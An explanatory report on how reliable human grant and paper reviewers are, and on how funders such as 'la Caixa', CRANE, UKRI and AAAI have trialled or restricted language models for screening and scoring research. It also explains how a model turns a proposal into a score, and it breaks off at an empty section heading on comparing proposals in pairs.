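# Language models as evaluators of research for funding and rewards: reliability, bias and safeguards

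## How do funders judge research, and how much do human reviewers agree?

Most research funders, universities and prize committees decide which research gets money and recognition by using peer review, in which other researchers in the field read and score the work. More than 95% of academic medical research funding goes through peer review, according to a literature review cited in *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026). Some funders have begun to try language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to read and write) as extra reviewers or as a first filter. How good these models need to be depends on how good human reviewers are, which researchers have been measuring for decades.

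### Grants and retrospective rewards

Grant reviewers judge a plan for research that nobody has done yet. They have to estimate both how likely the research is to succeed and how valuable that success would be, as Thelwall, Pride and colleagues explain in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026).

Retrospective rewards, such as prizes, go to finished work. Retroactive funding pays for results after they have proved useful, and the UK government distributes part of its core university funding based on the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment of past research. Reviewers of finished work can check the methods and findings and don't have to guess whether an experiment will succeed, but they still have to judge how important the work is.

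The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), the largest funder of social science in the UK, runs a fairly typical grant process, which Jerrim and de Vries (2020) describe in *Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?* After some initial checks, staff send each proposal to about five academics, hoping to get three usable reviews. The reviewers know who the applicant is. They comment on the proposal's originality, methods, value for money and likely impact, and grade it overall from 1 (poor) to 6 (outstanding). The council usually turns down proposals with a mean grade below 4.5 at this stage, which it calls "review rejected" in its *Peer review process*.

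The remaining applicants may write a two-page reply to their reviewers. Two panel members, the "introducers", then read the proposal, the reviews and the reply, and score the proposal on a ten-point scale. The proposals with the highest introducer scores go to the whole panel, 15 to 20 academics and a few users of research, who decide which are fundable and rank them. A final group, mostly panel chairs, decides the awards based on these rankings and the available budget. Between 2013 and 2018, about 21% of the proposals with reviewer scores won a grant, and in the ESRC's open call a fifth of the proposals with a mean grade of 5.75 or more were not funded.

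The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses a similar process but a reversed scale, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). About three assigned reviewers score each application. An early screening, called triage, removes the weakest applications, and a panel discusses the rest.

### Reliability, validity, bias and rank correlation

Suppose two reviewers score five proposals, A to E, on the six-point scale. The first gives them 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. The second gives them 4, 5, 3, 1 and 2. The second reviewer is a point stricter on average but ranks the proposals in a similar order, with only A and B swapped and D and E swapped.

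Spearman's rank correlation (rho) measures this on a scale from -1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For n works without ties, it equals 1 - 6S/(n(n² - 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Four of the five proposals differ in rank by one place, so S = 4 and rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8. The stricter marking does not affect rho, which suits a funder who needs a ranking.

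Reliability is how consistently repeated scoring of the same work gives the same result. The same reviewer can score the work twice. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* reports only moderate reliability when reviewers rescored the same material after two weeks. More often, a different person gives the second score, and the correlation between the two reviewers' scores is called inter-reviewer agreement.

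Validity, as distinct from agreement, is how far the score measures the quality of the research. Suppose D and E rely on interviews, A, B and C rely on surveys, and both reviewers distrust interviews. D could be the best of the five proposals and still rank near the bottom of both lists. This is bias, an error that runs in the same direction for a whole group of works. The rank correlation is still 0.8, and a third reviewer who also distrusted interviews would make the same error.

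Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, give the usual formal definition of reliability. Let V be the variance in scores that comes from differences between proposals and E the variance that comes from everything else. The reliability of one reviewer is

r = V / (V + E)

and under the standard assumptions this equals the correlation between two independent reviewers of the same proposal. One consequence is easy to overlook. If a sample contains only proposals of similar quality, V is small and r falls towards zero, even though the reviewers are no more careless than before. Statisticians call this range restriction.

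### What the agreement studies found

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) replicated the NIH's review procedure with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement among reviewers in scores or written critiques. Reviewers also differed in how they converted the same number of strengths and weaknesses into a grade. But Hamilton notes in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018) that the NIH had funded all of these proposals, some at once and others after revision.

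That is a severe range restriction. The Pier estimate was 0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14, from 83 ratings. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, Erosheva and colleagues found a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the mean of three. When they kept only the best-scoring 69% or less, their estimate also dropped to zero. They sorted the applications by the same ratings whose agreement they then measured, which lowers the estimate more than an independent sort would. The Pier result is therefore good evidence that reviewers struggle to tell good proposals from great ones, but not that they cannot tell good from bad.

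Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, collected far more reviews of each proposal, about 26. Their 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, half of which were versions that the NIH had originally turned down. The estimated reliability of three reviewers' overall scores was 0.2. Most of the proposals fell in the middle to upper part of the scale, so range restriction affects this figure somewhat too. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because publications and past grants are easy to count, but reviewers can agree on such counts even if they are not a valid sign of a good project.

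Agreement between reviewers is a little higher in real funding competitions than in laboratory studies, but still low. Jerrim and de Vries analysed 15,047 reviews of 4,144 ESRC proposals and found a correlation of about 0.2 between reviewers of the same proposal. About 83% of the variation in scores was between reviewers of the same proposal, and 17% was between proposals. The ESRC also lets applicants nominate reviewers, and these reviewers showed clear bias. 59% of them gave the top grade, compared with 17% of independent reviewers, and their scores were almost uncorrelated with the independent reviewers' scores (0.07).

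A single low score can greatly reduce a proposal's chance of funding. Among ESRC proposals with four reviews, 56% were funded when all four grades were 5 or 6, and 22% when one of the four was 3 or lower and the rest were 5 or 6. Some of the proposals with a low grade were no doubt weaker, but a comparison designed to allow for this still found that 54% were funded without a low grade and 27% with one. Given how little reviewers agree, getting a harsh reviewer is largely bad luck.

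In the largest and newest of these studies, Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that a single review had a reliability between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. Contrary to their expectations, specialists disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, possibly because specialists see more to argue about. Stable differences between reviewers, such as habitual harshness or leniency, explained only 3.1% of the variance in disagreement. Most of the variance came from the application itself or from the particular pairing of reviewer and application, so funders have little to gain from retraining or replacing individual reviewers.

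Reviewers agree more often about weak applications than about strong ones. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, applied a hypothetical funding line to reviewers' scores. Pairs of reviewers agreed on which side of the line an application fell for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of the gap is an artefact of the scale, because its unfundable range was much wider than its fundable range. The result still suggests that screening out weak applications is easier than identifying the best ones.

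In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, however, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015) report high agreement among the experts who assess proposals for the EU's Marie Curie research fellowships and training schemes. They warn that differences in procedure and statistics make direct comparison with other funders difficult.

Discussion brings the members of a panel closer to agreement, but according to Hamilton, earlier work by the Wisconsin group behind the Pier study found that it widened the differences between panels. Hesselberg and colleagues add that people may converge out of deference to a senior colleague. At UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the ESRC's parent body, panellists' scores correlate at 0.38 before the meeting, but these scores are not independent, as reviewers' scores are, because each panellist has already seen the reviewers' scores.

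### Running the whole process twice

One way to test a complete review system, including both reviewers and committee, is to run it twice on the same work. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, did this in 2014 and 2021. NeurIPS committees judge finished papers, so these experiments are also relevant to retrospective rewards.

In 2014, two conference committees reviewed the same 166 papers and reached opposite decisions on 43 of them (25.9%), as Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 882 papers, assigning each to two committees without telling the reviewers. The committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%). Accepting papers at random at the same rate would have produced disagreement on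 35.1%.

The two committees disagreed on 23% of all papers, but they disagreed more about the accepted ones. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. Random decisions would have given about 77%, so the reviewers did better than chance, but half of the conference programme still depended on which committee reviewed a paper. Rejections were more stable, since the other committee accepted only 14.9% of rejected papers.

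The two committees agreed less when they were more selective. They picked 29 and 25 of the papers for oral presentations and "spotlights", the conference's marks of distinction, and three papers were on both lists. Prize committees choose in much the same way, so this overlap may be the most relevant figure for prizes, although the organisers also considered breadth of interest when they chose these papers.

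Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the committee members in charge of the disputed papers to explain the disagreements. In 48% of the answers, they said the paper was borderline. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Some disagreements were matters of taste, while in others one committee had found a faulty proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. Some authors responded only to the reviewers of the copy with the better scores, which may have skewed the experiment's results.

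### What averaging can do

One reviewer's random errors partly offset another's. In the mean of k independent reviewers, the variance V between proposals stays as it was and the error variance shrinks from E to E/k. The reliability of the mean is then V/(V + E/k), and rewriting this in terms of r gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of the mean of k reviewers = k·r / (1 + (k - 1)·r)

Thelwall and colleagues found an average correlation of r = 0.24 between UKRI reviewers, which is the reliability of a single reviewer. The formula gives three reviewers together a reliability of 0.72/1.48 = 0.49, and ten a reliability of 2.4/3.16 = 0.76. The table applies the formula to some of the other figures above. Its first row starts from 0.08, the single-reviewer reliability implied by Forscher and colleagues' three-reviewer result.

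| Proposals | Source of r | 1 reviewer | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 10 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, middling to high quality | Forscher and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| ESRC, all with scores | Jerrim and de Vries | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| UKRI, open calls | Thelwall and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| NIH, full range | Erosheva and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

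By a common rule of thumb, 0.75 is "good". The four Norwegian funders now use 3 to 5 reviewers per application and would need 8 to 14 to reach that level.

The formula assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. If all the reviewers share a prejudice, as in the interview example, its effect is included in V as if it were signal, so a panel of ten can be highly reliable and still be wrong.

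### Why there is no correct score

All of these studies compare reviewers with one another. Erosheva and colleagues state that grant review has no accepted gold standard, so there are no right answers to compare reviewers' judgments with.

Experts disagree too much for their opinions to provide a reliable standard for judging research. In fields with competing schools, a proposal's score may depend on whether the reviewer and applicant belong to the same school. Even co-authors ranking their joint papers disagreed about which was better about a third of the time, in a survey alongside the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

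Luck affects later results, so they are a less objective test of a proposal than they appear. Thelwall and colleagues give the example of a sound idea for a vaccine that researchers have to abandon because of unexpected side effects. A funder who marked that proposal down in hindsight would be punishing bad luck. Citations and patents are also disputed as measures of quality, and most rejected proposals leave no results to count.

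Funding decisions also affect the later results used to judge reviewers. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) describes a Dutch study of early-career applicants who scored just above or just below a funding line, with almost identical scores. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much further funding as the losers, partly because the losers applied less often. A reviewer who had backed the winners would seem to have predicted their success, although much of the difference came from the award itself.

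With those reservations, scores do have some value in predicting a grant's later results. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants in which a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-up patents. A reanalysis showed that this association came from the top 2% of scores. Scores between the top 2% and the top 20%, where the NIH usually has to set its funding cutoff, had essentially no relationship to these outcomes.

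Tests of a language model as a reviewer therefore have to compare its scores with human ones, which limits what the tests can show. Even if a model's score for every proposal equalled the average of infinitely many reviewers, its expected correlation with one real reviewer would be the square root of r, which is 0.49 for r = 0.24. Its expected correlation with the mean of three reviewers would be 0.70. A modest correlation may thus be due in large part to noise in the human scores. If the correlation is high, it would show that the model judges as reviewers do, including any bias the reviewers share.

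### More applications, fewer weak ones

Funders could make their judgments more reliable by using more reviewers per proposal, but they are moving towards fewer because the number of proposals is growing quickly. In *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, the Research on Research Institute reports figures it gathered from 12 funders in six countries. Applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025. Growth ranged from 14% for postdoctoral fellowships at the British Academy to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

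A funder that received 1,000 proposals in 2022 and sought three reviews for each needed 3,000 reviews. If its proposals grew at the average rate, it needed 4,710 reviews in 2025 to keep three per proposal, and would have needed 15,700 to get ten per proposal.

The proposals have also become harder to tell apart. Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026) reports from the same analysis that 5% fell below the quality threshold in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018. If the range of quality has really narrowed, V is shrinking and a funder learns less from each reviewer's score. Some funders already draw lots among proposals that pass a first review.

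Geraint Rees of University College London and RoRI's director James Wilsdon, who published the figures in *Nature*, suspect that applicants' use of generative AI caused much of the increase, though they acknowledge that nobody can yet determine how much. They think a ban on such use would be unenforceable. They recommend that funders give more weight to the research team and its record than to the written proposal, and use AI to draw up the shortlist.

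## Where are language models already used to decide on research money?

Most funders still have people judge proposals. DORA, an initiative to reform research assessment, reports that most funders prohibit AI in scientific triage, though several use it to match applications with assessors. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) lists funders in China, Russia, Canada and Norway that have automated systems to find reviewers. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses machine learning to match reviewers with proposals and analyse their reports, but not to decide on merit, according to the consultancy Technopolis Group.

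The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona and CRANE, a UK network of cyber security researchers, have used AI to reject proposals before peer review. US officials used ChatGPT when they terminated humanities grants.

### The "la Caixa" filter

The foundation, one of the largest charities in southern Europe, runs a competition for biomedical research in Spain and Portugal. It gets 500 to 700 applications a year and funds roughly one in twenty. About 200 remote reviewers score the proposals from 1 to 8, and the applicants with the best 80 or so proposals go on to an interview. Reviewers had complained that many proposals were immature, which is partly why the foundation began filtering them before peer review.

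The filter consists of three language models, two versions of BioLinkBERT and one of BioELECTRA. They are an older and much smaller type of model than those behind ChatGPT, and they classify text instead of writing answers. The foundation trained them on the full text of past proposals, without personal and organisational details, and on the scores reviewers had given. Each model puts a new proposal in a bottom, middle or top class. In 2023, the bottom class covered scores below 5.54 and the top class covered scores above 6.19. The filter flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class.

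Two people who have served on the competition's selection committees then look at every flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt about removing a proposal, it goes to peer review with the rest. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues explain that this check also matters legally, because EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions.

In 2022 the foundation ran the filter alongside the normal competition, without acting on the results, to see how the flagged proposals fared. It put the filter into operation in 2023. The table adds the 2025 figures from *When AI rejects your grant proposal*.

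| Round | Proposals | Flagged by all three models | Put back by the human checkers | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial run) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 (on paper only) |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

In 2025 the foundation removed 11% of the applications and sent the other 638 to peer review, and 34 of those won funding. It defends the filter by saying, "We are taking away proposals that have no chance of being finally selected."

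The trial run shows that this is not quite true, because one of the 86 proposals that the filter and the checkers would have removed won a grant in the real competition. With a success rate of about 5%, 86 proposals chosen at random would have included about four winners, so the filter probably did better than chance, but one case is too few to tell how much better.

The human check did not help here. Over 2022 and 2023, the checkers put back 65 flagged proposals, none of which won a grant. Both checkers agreed to discard the one flagged proposal that won. They would also have discarded another winner, one of 13 unflagged proposals that the foundation had mixed in with the flagged ones. Both winning projects looked very different from those that normally succeed in this competition.

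In the live rounds nobody reviews the removed proposals, so only a trial run can show how many of them deserved a grant. The foundation also plans to retrain the models every year and to count removed proposals as examples of the bottom class, even though they never received a score. If the filter wrongly removes an unusual proposal, the next version of the models may learn to repeat that mistake.

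The scores that the models learn to predict are also open to question. In the 2020 competition, proposals moved by an average of 3.79 places out of 12 between the remote reviews and the interviews. The foundation considers the interviews essential for this reason, but the filter is applied long before them and depends on the less settled judgement of the remote reviews.

Because these models output no explanations, the foundation's team developed a method to trace their results. The method runs the models on each section of a proposal separately and on the full text with one section left out. The "quality score" is one minus the probability that the proposal belongs in the bottom class. For one proposal, the score rose when the team left out the section on ethical and social issues. An applicant could learn from this which section lowered the score, but not what was wrong with it.

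### CRANE and its "AI triage"

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, part of UKRI, funds CRANE to strengthen cyber security research in the UK. In its June 2026 call for proposals, CRANE (2026) offered about £580,000 in total, with awards of up to £50,000 for projects of up to nine months. Applicants had until 31 July to submit up to 4,000 words, and CRANE expected to tell them the outcome by 11 September, six weeks later.

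CRANE listed seven criteria for assessing proposals: fit to the call, research quality and novelty, importance of the threat, deliverability, outputs and legacy, value for money, and responsible research. It told applicants that it "may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. CRANE's June 2026 slides on the call say any such use would be "subject to institutional limitations". Neither document names a tool or mentions that a proposal might fail without a reviewer seeing it.

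On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that CRANE had used AI to reject half of the applications before any person read them. Academics were dismayed. The call had allowed AI in the initial assessment, but an applicant could reasonably have expected an accountable reviewer behind every rejection. The call's research topics included how to keep meaningful human control and avoid automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

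UKRI also drew criticism. Ten days later CRANE promised to review all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026). Confidentiality was another point of dispute, because CRANE had promised to share proposals only with its management team and peer reviewers. The press coverage listed in the University of Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?* includes a Research Professional article headed "Funder defends data security after 'AI-based triage' row". In early December, CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page listed the call as closed and gave no outcome, although the projects were due to start between October and December.

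CRANE took a much greater risk than "la Caixa". "la Caixa" had several years of its own proposals and scores to train and test its models on, and it removed about a tenth of the applications after two people had checked each one. CRANE launched in July 2025, so it must have had few or no past applications to test a tool on, and it removed half of its applicants without any human check.

The size of the cut matters because, as Technopolis Group points out, the decisive choices in a competitive call are often among mid-ranked proposals. A filter that removes the weakest tenth can make mistakes and still lose few winners, but one that removes half has to get many close cases right. Thelwall and colleagues found that their best model, Gemma 3 27B, agreed with UKRI reviewers slightly less than the reviewers agreed with one another. They suggest using models to help identify the weakest proposals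 for quick rejection, which supports a filter like the one at "la Caixa" more than CRANE's. Technopolis Group also cites evidence from a national programme in India that automated screening can exclude promising proposals before any expert sees them.

### What funders' rules allow

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds investigator-led research across the EU, has the strictest detailed rules. Its guidelines, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (23 March 2026), forbid reviewers to ask an AI system for any explicit or implicit assessment of a proposal's merit. Reviewers may not have a model draft their review, even if they revise it afterwards, or have it check whether their own review has missed something important. They also may not use an AI summary in place of reading the proposal.

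These bans apply even when the model runs on the reviewer's own computer and no data leave it. Besides protecting confidentiality, the council holds that "assessing scientific merit and forming judgment are human responsibilities", and a more accurate or more secure model would not remove this objection. Reviewers may still use AI to polish or translate a review and to search for information on the topic. With a secure tool they may also turn their own bullet points into paragraphs, provided the tool adds no new judgements.

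In Wellcome's *Funders joint statement*, UK funders forbid reviewers to put confidential applications into generative AI tools to develop their reviews. The funders also state that they "do not use generative AI tools to make funding decisions", but reserve the right to process applications with tools that they have checked for security. It is unclear where processing ends and deciding begins. Using a filter to remove a proposal before review is in effect a funding decision, even if the funder calls it triage.

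In *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, UKRI reserves the right to reject any application that names a person found to have committed misconduct with generative AI, and to bar that person from applying again, indefinitely if necessary.

In the US and Australia, the main bans date from 2023. The NIH prohibited reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write reviews, after a group of researchers warned it that allowing ChatGPT to do so would set "a dangerous precedent". STM Publishing News' *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review* recounts that the Australian Research Council followed on 7 July 2023, when it learned of reviews that ChatGPT had apparently written. Both agencies were concerned about factual errors, breaches of confidentiality and bias. According to Times Higher Education, the NIH added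 a rule in July 2025 that makes applications substantially developed by AI ineligible.

Funders may find such bans hard to enforce. Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey said they had used AI tools while reviewing papers. The survey did not cover grant proposals, but the same people often review both.

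### UKRI's reforms

UKRI has strong reasons to look for faster methods. Over seven years, the number of applications it received rose by more than 80% while the number of grants it awarded halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. It has promised to cut processing times by at least half by 2031. Salmon (2026) reports in *The challenges of grant assessment reform* that UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, told MPs the organisation had "gulped" when he set that target.

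In September 2026, the month of the CRANE dispute, UKRI announced eight measures to start in October. Most don't depend on AI. UKRI will limit applications to some popular calls, offer larger and longer grants for strategic priorities, and interview applicants for some higher-risk awards. It will also make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. A pilot of that method cut the time between deadline and decision by 53–65%, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*.

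UKRI is also testing triage, but its own staff will decide which applications to reject. It plans to test AI in a retrospective trial that compares a model's conclusions about past applications with the panels' decisions, so no applicant can lose a grant because of the trial. UKRI says that human judgement will remain central to its funding decisions.

It has also given outside researchers access to data on up to 2,000 proposals. One team, described in the Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant*, is simulating panels on funded and unfunded applications to measure how AI support affects the consistency and speed of decisions and the reviewers' workload.

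### Smaller trials and an award without an application

Several smaller programmes have tried AI at the shortlisting stage. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a test on more than 200 past applications. The AI system ranked them all and wrote detailed reports in two days for about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process. It did as well as generalist reviewers at spotting the proposals that the programme had gone on to fund. Judging the system against the programme's earlier choices builds in any blind spots those choices had.

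Other programmes give models narrower tasks. MIT Solve's *The future of grant making* reports that a screener based on GPT-4, released in 2023, was most reliable at checking basic eligibility and fit with the funder's priorities. *Using Large Language Models for Educational Grant Review* describes how the University of California, San Francisco, uses a model for its educational grants to check word counts and timelines and to summarise reviewers' comments for human readers. These uses are much less risky than judging merit because an error in a word count, for example, is easy to find and correct.

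A programme at Imperial College London funds researchers without requiring them to apply. Its staff developed an AI tool that looks for climate-related research close to commercial use. Joanna Sadler, a chemist at the University of Edinburgh who engineers bacteria to turn disposable cutlery into the solvent acetone, received an email offering her an unconditional £35,000 to advance her work. She only realised the offer was genuine after meeting the team, according to Science's *AI enters the grant game, picking winners*.

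This is closer to a retrospective reward than an ordinary grant is, because the tool selects from existing research. It also spares researchers the work of writing proposals and removes the incentive to produce them in bulk with AI. But researchers whom the tool overlooks have no application to cite and may never know that they were considered.

### Conferences and national assessment

The largest official use of language models to evaluate finished work has been at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). AAAI (2025) announced the pilot in May 2025. The conference received nearly 29,000 papers, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. After AAAI removed papers that broke the submission rules, 22,977 remained. Each received at least two human reviews and one from a system built on OpenAI's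 GPT-5. The system produced all of its reviews in under 24 hours.

In a survey afterwards, authors and committee members found the AI reviews useful and preferred them to human reviews for technical accuracy and suggestions for improvement, but thought they gave too much weight to minor problems. About one in seven of the committee members and chairs who responded said that an AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper, and more than half said that it had not. These answers measure satisfaction and influence, not whether the conference accepted better papers as a result.

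Verma, an information scientist, is more sceptical of AI reviewing. He led a study in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference that had accepted fewer than 25% of its submissions. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and o3-mini accepted nearly all of the papers, and o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two thirds. The researchers had not given the models a target acceptance rate, and newer models may be stricter. Leniency need not spoil a ranking, because a conference can take the top quarter of papers whatever their scores. But it would make a model useless to a funder that asked only whether each proposal was good enough.

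National assessment bodies have also looked into model scores. *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025), a handbook for research funders, includes a case study on AI scoring of journal articles for the UK bodies that give universities their core funding. Averaging scores over many articles from each department would reduce random error, but a bias against one kind of research could still cost a whole department money.

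### Arguments between funders and researchers

Supporters of AI screening argue mainly that the present system is too burdensome. The UK science minister, Chris McDonald, has described funding competitions as a "value-destroying activity", and "la Caixa" presents its filter as a way to spare reviewers from assessing hopeless proposals. But when the foundation discussed the 2022 trial with the people who had checked the flagged proposals, many doubted that the savings were worth the effort.

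The 2025 figures partly support both sides. Two people had to check each of the 122 flagged proposals, making 244 checks. If a proposal normally gets three or four remote reviews, removing 76 proposals saved between 228 and 304 reviews. The number of readings hardly changed, so the saving in reviewers' time depends on the checks being much quicker than full reviews, as the foundation says they are. Much of that saving would disappear if the checkers read more carefully to catch unusual proposals.

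A more fundamental objection is that models favour proposals that resemble past successes. Science|Business reports that the "la Caixa" trial is contentious because language models cannot understand proposals and only compare their wording statistically with earlier ones. Whether models understand anything is debated, but the description of the comparison fits these three classifiers well. The foundation accepts that they may flag a good proposal for being too innovative, and it relies on the checkers to notice. A general-purpose model that follows written criteria avoids this problem because it does not need a funder's past scores.

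Geraint Rees thinks the danger extends to general-purpose models, because the systems that write proposals and those that review them have learned from the same work. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose 'existential threat' to how grants are awarded*, he predicts, "It's just going to measure how well agents simulate what funders have previously rewarded." Rees still supports AI shortlisting.

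The "la Caixa" checkers also worried about inherited bias. The same limited group of people reviews for the foundation every year, and a model trained on their scores could learn their prejudices about gender or native language even without seeing applicants' names. Before the trial, the foundation had looked for systematic bias in its past reviews, such as by gender and geography, and found none, but it is still widening its pool of reviewers.

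Some checkers asked not to be told which proposals the models had flagged, since knowing might influence them. The foundation refused because the checkers would then have to review every proposal in full. It told them that wrongly rejecting a proposal was worse than reviewing one unnecessarily, so they should put a proposal back if in doubt.

They also suggested drawing lots among all proposals that pass the initial screening, which they considered cheaper and fairer. The foundation rejected this because about 30% of the proposals that reach peer review are still immature, and a lottery at that point could not guarantee outstanding winners.

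## How does a language model turn a proposal or paper into a score?

Most newer systems, unlike the "la Caixa" filter, rely on a general-purpose language model and tell it in ordinary language what to look for.

### The simplest procedure

Thelwall and colleagues scored 2,267 UKRI proposals in this way. They converted the PDFs to plain text and then gave the model a prompt, which is the text it has to respond to. The prompt had four parts:

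1. An instruction to act as an expert academic reviewer, with UKRI's published criteria, such as whether the methods suit the aims and whether the team has the right skills.
2. UKRI's six-point scale, with a short description of each grade.
3. The format of the answer: a written assessment followed by a score, with fractions allowed.
4. The text of the proposal.

UKRI supplied only the vision and approach sections of each proposal, so the model had to judge the team, ethics and costs from whatever information those sections contained.

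A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the model computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these numbers into probabilities, usually with this formula:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / (sum of exp(z(j)/T) over all tokens j)

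The model then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model draws less likely tokens.

The model generates the score as a token, like the rest of its text, and no separate part of the system measures the quality of the research. Suppose the model has finished its assessment and the only likely scores are 3, 4 and 5, with z values of 0, 1.8 and 1.1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 10%, 60% and 30%. At a temperature of 0.5, they are 2%, 79% and 19%.

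### Why the same proposal can get different scores

In this example, the same proposal would get a 4 in about six runs out of ten and a 3 or 5 in the rest. The written assessment adds variation because the model draws its words at random too. If one run opens with "ambitious" and another with "overambitious", the rest of the text may differ, and so may the score.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always choose the most probable token, but the output can still change between runs. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces this to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the last digits of a sum. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the order depends on the batch. When two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can decide which one is chosen. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026)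 measured such effects at temperatures above zero and found them significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but negligible near 0 or 1. These effects are therefore most likely to change the score of a proposal on the border between two grades.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that companies offering models online may also replace a model with a new version under the same name. A funder that scored half its proposals before such a change and half after would have used two different models without knowing it. The funder can avoid this by running a downloaded model on its own computers.

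Scores also depend on details of the prompt that should not matter. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 13 numerical scales and converted all the grades to a range of 0 to 100. On tasks that call for judgement, such as grading a piece of writing, an average of 19.9% of the grades differed by more than 10 points from those on a 0–5 scale, compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers. Some of these differences are probably ordinary variation between runs, and some of the scales were deliberately odd, such as 0.74 to 1.48. The tests did not involve research, and stronger models were less sensitive to the scale. For reviews of research papers, *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that the review form strongly influences how well a model's scores agree with human ones. A funder should therefore fix the scale and the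 form before scoring any proposals.

### Averaging, splitting the text and assigning personas

The easiest way to reduce random variation is to run the model several times and average the scores. If four runs give a 4 and one gives a 5, the mean of 4.2 puts the proposal slightly ahead of one that got five 4s. Thelwall and colleagues wrote five versions of their request, which began with words such as "Assess", "Judge" or "Critically evaluate", and combined each with a long and a short version of the criteria to get ten scores per proposal. They suggest that different wordings draw on different parts of the model's stored knowledge.

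In that study, the rank correlation between Gemma 3 27B's averaged scores and the reviewers' mean scores was 0.24 with five runs and 0.26 with ten, so the extra runs added little. Averaging also cannot remove a bias that is the same in every run.

A full proposal can exceed 30,000 tokens, and models tend to reason less well about very long texts. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, therefore had GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that runs on a single graphics processor, review proposals in four parts: vision and approach, the team, the budget, and ethics. Each part came with the other sections needed to understand it. The budget, for example, came with the project summary and the list of core staff but not the full research plan, so it could be harder for the model to detect that the plan needs more staff than the budget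 pays for.

They also built a "council" of five personas, because a single review can be one-sided. The Cost Analyst, Ethics Assessor, Tech Evangelist, Methodological Sceptic and Impact Champion each review the proposal separately. They then rank one another's anonymised reviews, and a chair combines the reviews, giving less weight to unusual comments. All five are the same model with different instructions. The instructions can direct its attention to costs or ethics but cannot supply knowledge it lacks, and the personas are likely to share many errors. In tests on six proposals, the council did no better than a single reading, whereas reviewing by section caught more planted flaws and gave more consistent scores.

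### Comparing proposals in pairs

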